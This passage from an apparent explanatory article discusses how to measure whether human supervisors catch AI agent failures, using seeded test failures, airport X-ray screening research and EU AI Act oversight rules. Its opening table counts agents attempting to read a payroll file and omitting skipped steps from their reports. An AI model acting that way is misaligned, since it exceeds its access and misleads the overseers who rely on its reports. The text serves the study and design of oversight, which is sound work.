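| Attempt to read the payroll file | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Skipped step missing from the report | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

Supervisors catch 73% of skipped steps overall, but only 40% late in the shift. The late-shift figure is based on 15 cases, so the true rate could be from about 20% to 64%, and the company should collect more cases before it rearranges its shifts.

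### How many seeded failures are enough

If supervisors miss a share m of failures, the chance that they catch all n failures planted as a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. If they do catch all n, their miss rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of a perfect score is about 5%.

| Seeded failures | Missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
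| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

A team that catches all 30 seeded failures may still miss one failure in ten. To show that it misses fewer than one in a hundred, the team would have to catch about 300 seeded failures in a row.

Waiting for real failures would take too long. At one failure per 2,000 hours, a single agent running continuously would take about 68 years (600,000 hours) to produce 300. A hundred agents would take 250 days, but the company could count the misses only if it had another way to find every failure. With one seeded failure in every ten hours of supervision, ten full-time supervisors would reach 300 in seven and a half weeks. Each supervisor would have faced only 30, so the company could rule out only miss rates above about 10% for any one person.

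Breaking down the results makes the samples even smaller. If the 300 cases cover five types of failure and eight hours of the shift, each combination has only seven or eight cases, and people who catch all of them could still miss a third of such failures in general. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, whereas 300 copies of the same wrong discount would mostly test whether people can spot that discount.

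### Fake threats in airport luggage

Airports have used seeded failures for many years. Threat image projection, or TIP, inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the scan again without the fake image. If not, staff search the bag.

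*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers four years of this testing at a European airport, with 1.2 million fake threats and 728 screeners. The system added a fake to 2.9% of bags. To find out how many fakes it takes to compare screeners, the researchers first measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people and not chance. When average hit rates were below 90%, about 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of roughly 0.7, enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining.

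Over the four years, screeners caught more and more of the fakes. Their scores bunched near the top, which made it harder to tell good screeners from average ones. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 fakes in the first half-year and 189 in the last. A reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 fakes in the last half-year, more than any screener saw.

The study also compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who scored better on the fakes also did better in these tests. A TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing, which for an average screener would mean a rise from 79% to about 85%. TIP scores are therefore related to real detection, but they overestimate it. The hit rate in the covert tests was 79%, lower than for the fakes,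 and Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who scores 90% would catch 90% of real threats.

Some fakes are too easy to detect because they look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought that about a third of the images contained flaws and looked unrealistic. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) also examines this problem. Screeners may also come to recognise particular images. Each type of machine had about 1,000 images, showing some 250 items from four angles each, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. At the average rate, someone who worked there for all four years would have seen each item about four times. The data can't separate this familiarity from real improvement. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual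 Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) had already recommended using a large library of representative items and basing scores on plenty of data.

The system at this airport also gave no usable false alarm rate, because screeners reject many real bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. The study had no comparison group that worked without fake threats, so it doesn't show that inserting them makes screeners better at finding real ones.

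Companies that supervise AI agents could adopt the covert tests as well as the fakes. They could hire outsiders to make an agent misbehave in a sealed copy of the company's systems, without telling the supervisors. A few such tests would show whether the supervisors' scores on routine seeded failures are too high.

### Whether seeding changes the behaviour it measures

Seeding makes failures more common, and people miss a smaller share of failures when they are common. If agents take 100 actions an hour and have one real failure every 2,000 hours, one action in 200,000 is a failure. Seeding a failure every ten hours raises this to about one in 1,000. The company then measures the hit rate on a job with about 200 times as many failures as the job without seeding.

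This biases the measurement but probably improves safety, as long as the seeding continues. A company that seeds failures for a month, reports a good hit rate and then stops has measured conditions that no longer exist. If it keeps seeding at the same rate, the test becomes part of the oversight and the hit rate stays relevant.

Seeding failures may help little if they are rare. In the laboratory searches for tools, people still missed 30% of targets when one image in 100 contained one, and the seeded failures in this example are only a tenth as common. Matching the airport's 2.9% would take about three seeded failures an hour. At two minutes each, they would take up a tenth of the supervisor's time, and a real failure could occur while the supervisor was dealing with a fake one.

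Supervisors may also stop taking failures seriously. In the example, 200 of every 201 failures are fake, so someone who finds a real one has good reason to think it is another test. Supervisors should therefore have to complete the normal response, up to the point where it becomes costly, before anyone tells them whether the failure was real. Buser and colleagues describe a related danger at airports, where screeners who only see fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it doesn't contain one. Partly for this reason, Buser and colleagues want covert tests to continue.

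A company can measure how much the seeding rate affects detection by varying it. It could insert a failure every ten hours in some weeks and every forty hours in others, in random order and without telling the supervisors. If supervisors catch 80% of the failures in the weeks with more of them and 65% in the weeks with fewer, they will probably catch less than 65% when failures occur at their natural rate of once in 2,000 hours. If the two detection rates hardly differ, the company can be more confident in its result, though even one failure every forty hours is 50 times the natural rate.

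### Proposals for judging oversight

At a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in summer 2025, researchers from several disciplines discussed how to evaluate oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, presents the resulting agenda. It proposes measures for the organisation (such as documentation and cost), the supervisors (knowledge, motivation and mental load), the AI system (performance with and without oversight) and the supporting software (how well it helps people detect failures). For interventions, it suggests measuring time to resolution and whether people followed the agreed procedure.

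Comparing performance with and without oversight comes closest to what a company wants to know, but it is impractical when failures are rare. At one failure per 2,000 hours, observing even 100 failures in each condition would take 400,000 hours in total, half of them unsupervised. Testing with seeded failures avoids this problem but measures only the supervisors' part in preventing harm. Documentation and motivation are easier to measure, but a motivated team with good documentation may still miss most silent failures.

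A framework that grew out of the same seminar, by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It distinguishes three increasingly demanding goals. People may only take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, they may also detect its errors, or they may work with it so well that the combination outperforms either alone. It also lists what has to be in place for monitoring and intervention to succeed. A seeded failure could test each of these conditions:

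| Condition | What to record in a test |
|---|---|
| The information is available | Whether any screen the supervisor uses showed a sign of the failure |
| The supervisor detects it | Whether and when they noticed the sign |
| The supervisor interprets it correctly | Whether they named the right problem |
| The supervisor is able to act | Whether they had the authority and skill to respond |
| The intervention is feasible | Whether the response would have worked in time |

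This makes the result more useful than a hit rate alone. If most misses occur in the first row, the company needs a better display, and training people to concentrate would not help.

The framework includes a template for documenting who monitors what, how often, and when they should intervene. It covers people who check individual outputs, developers who watch for trends, and staff who enforce legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. The template can expose gaps like this before anything goes wrong, but Gaube and colleagues have not shown that teams who use it catch more failures. Neither proposal sets a minimum hit rate.

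### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and safety components of critical infrastructure and of some products. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it runs for days. The Act doesn't cover AI built and used solely for scientific research, so many automated laboratories are probably exempt.

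Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop the systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them into the system where feasible, or specifies what the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has to do. The supervisor must be able to:

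- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

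The law is unusual in mentioning automation bias, but the duty it imposes is weak. The provider has to enable supervisors to be aware of the bias, but nobody has to show that supervisors resist it. In the life-support experiment, a warning alone worked less well than seeing the software fail.

Article 14 doesn't set a share of failures that a supervisor must catch, or a time limit for catching them. Article 15 does require providers to state the AI system's accuracy in its instructions. Article 14 comes closest to setting a number in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. Two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each catches 60% of wrong matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 84%, but the law doesn't require anyone to measure how many they catch.

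In the report by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg writes that it remains open when oversight counts as sufficiently effective and how to achieve this for more autonomous agents. The seminar's legal working group went further and asked whether the Act permits highly autonomous AI in high-risk settings at all.

### When the duties apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

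Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company starts selling a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without complying with Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

The amendment cites the late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, a provider that follows it can presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without standards, companies must work out for themselves what effective oversight means. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the requirements, including Articles 14 and 26. A standard or guideline could describe a test with seeded failures without any change to the law.

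### Supervising autonomous machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse vehicles, to have a supervisory function where relevant. This function must send information to a person at a distance, alert them to dangerous situations that need intervention, and let them stop or restart the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive, so it stops if the monitoring link breaks.

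Under the regulation, machines must also not overload operators with information. If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give a warning by sound or light, and the operator must be able to check at any time that the warning device works. These rules don't require anyone to measure how often people respond to the warnings in time. Machines specially built for research and used temporarily in laboratories are exempt.

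The 2026 amendment also stops Article 14 from applying directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It has to carry over Article 14, which covers how manufacturers design for oversight, but does not have to carry over Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent supervisors.

### Whether the law should require a performance test

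Without a test, a company can satisfy Article 14 on paper with a trained supervisor, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, even if the supervisor would miss most silent failures. A performance test would expose this while letting companies choose how to reach the required result. Airport security provides a precedent. According to Buser and colleagues, the EU prescribes extra training for screeners who score below a threshold on the fake threats.

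The main practical objection is that a pass mark is unreliable unless the test is large. The table shows how often supervisors would pass if the law allowed no misses.

| True miss rate | Chance of passing with 30 seeded failures | Chance of passing with 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 74% |
| 1% | 74% | 5% |
| 5% | 21% | Almost none |
| 10% | 4% | Almost none |

If a team must catch every seeded failure to pass, a team that misses one failure in 20 passes a test with 30 of them about a fifth of the time, and could repeat the test until it passed. With 300 seeded failures, even a team that misses only one in 1,000 fails about a quarter of the time. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer to good teams but requires still more seeded failures.

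Companies would also have a reason to choose easy failures, and the unrealistic airport images show that this can happen even without bad intent. An outside body could supply the failures, but it would need to know each company's systems well. A single pass mark can't suit every job. Catching 60% of errors in draft reports may be enough, while 99% is too low if the remaining 1% would blow up a reactor that has no automatic shutdown. The Dagstuhl legal group points out that any threshold for sufficient oversight involves a value judgement. A pass mark for individual supervisors would also increase the risk, which Gaube and colleagues warn about, that they become scapegoats for failures of design or organisation.

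These are good arguments against a single pass mark, but weaker ones against a duty to test. The law could require deployers of high-risk systems to seed failures by a standard method and report the hit rate, false alarm rate, delays and number of cases to regulators. Regulators could then compare similar companies and learn what hit rates are achievable, which nobody knows for most kinds of AI supervision. Small companies that use the same system in the same way could pool their results.

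A fixed number makes sense where a company's own safety case depends on one. If the company assumes that its plant operators fail to stop an accident one time in ten, it should have to demonstrate that rate for the specific alarm and response. Thirty realistic drills in a row without a failure would be just enough.
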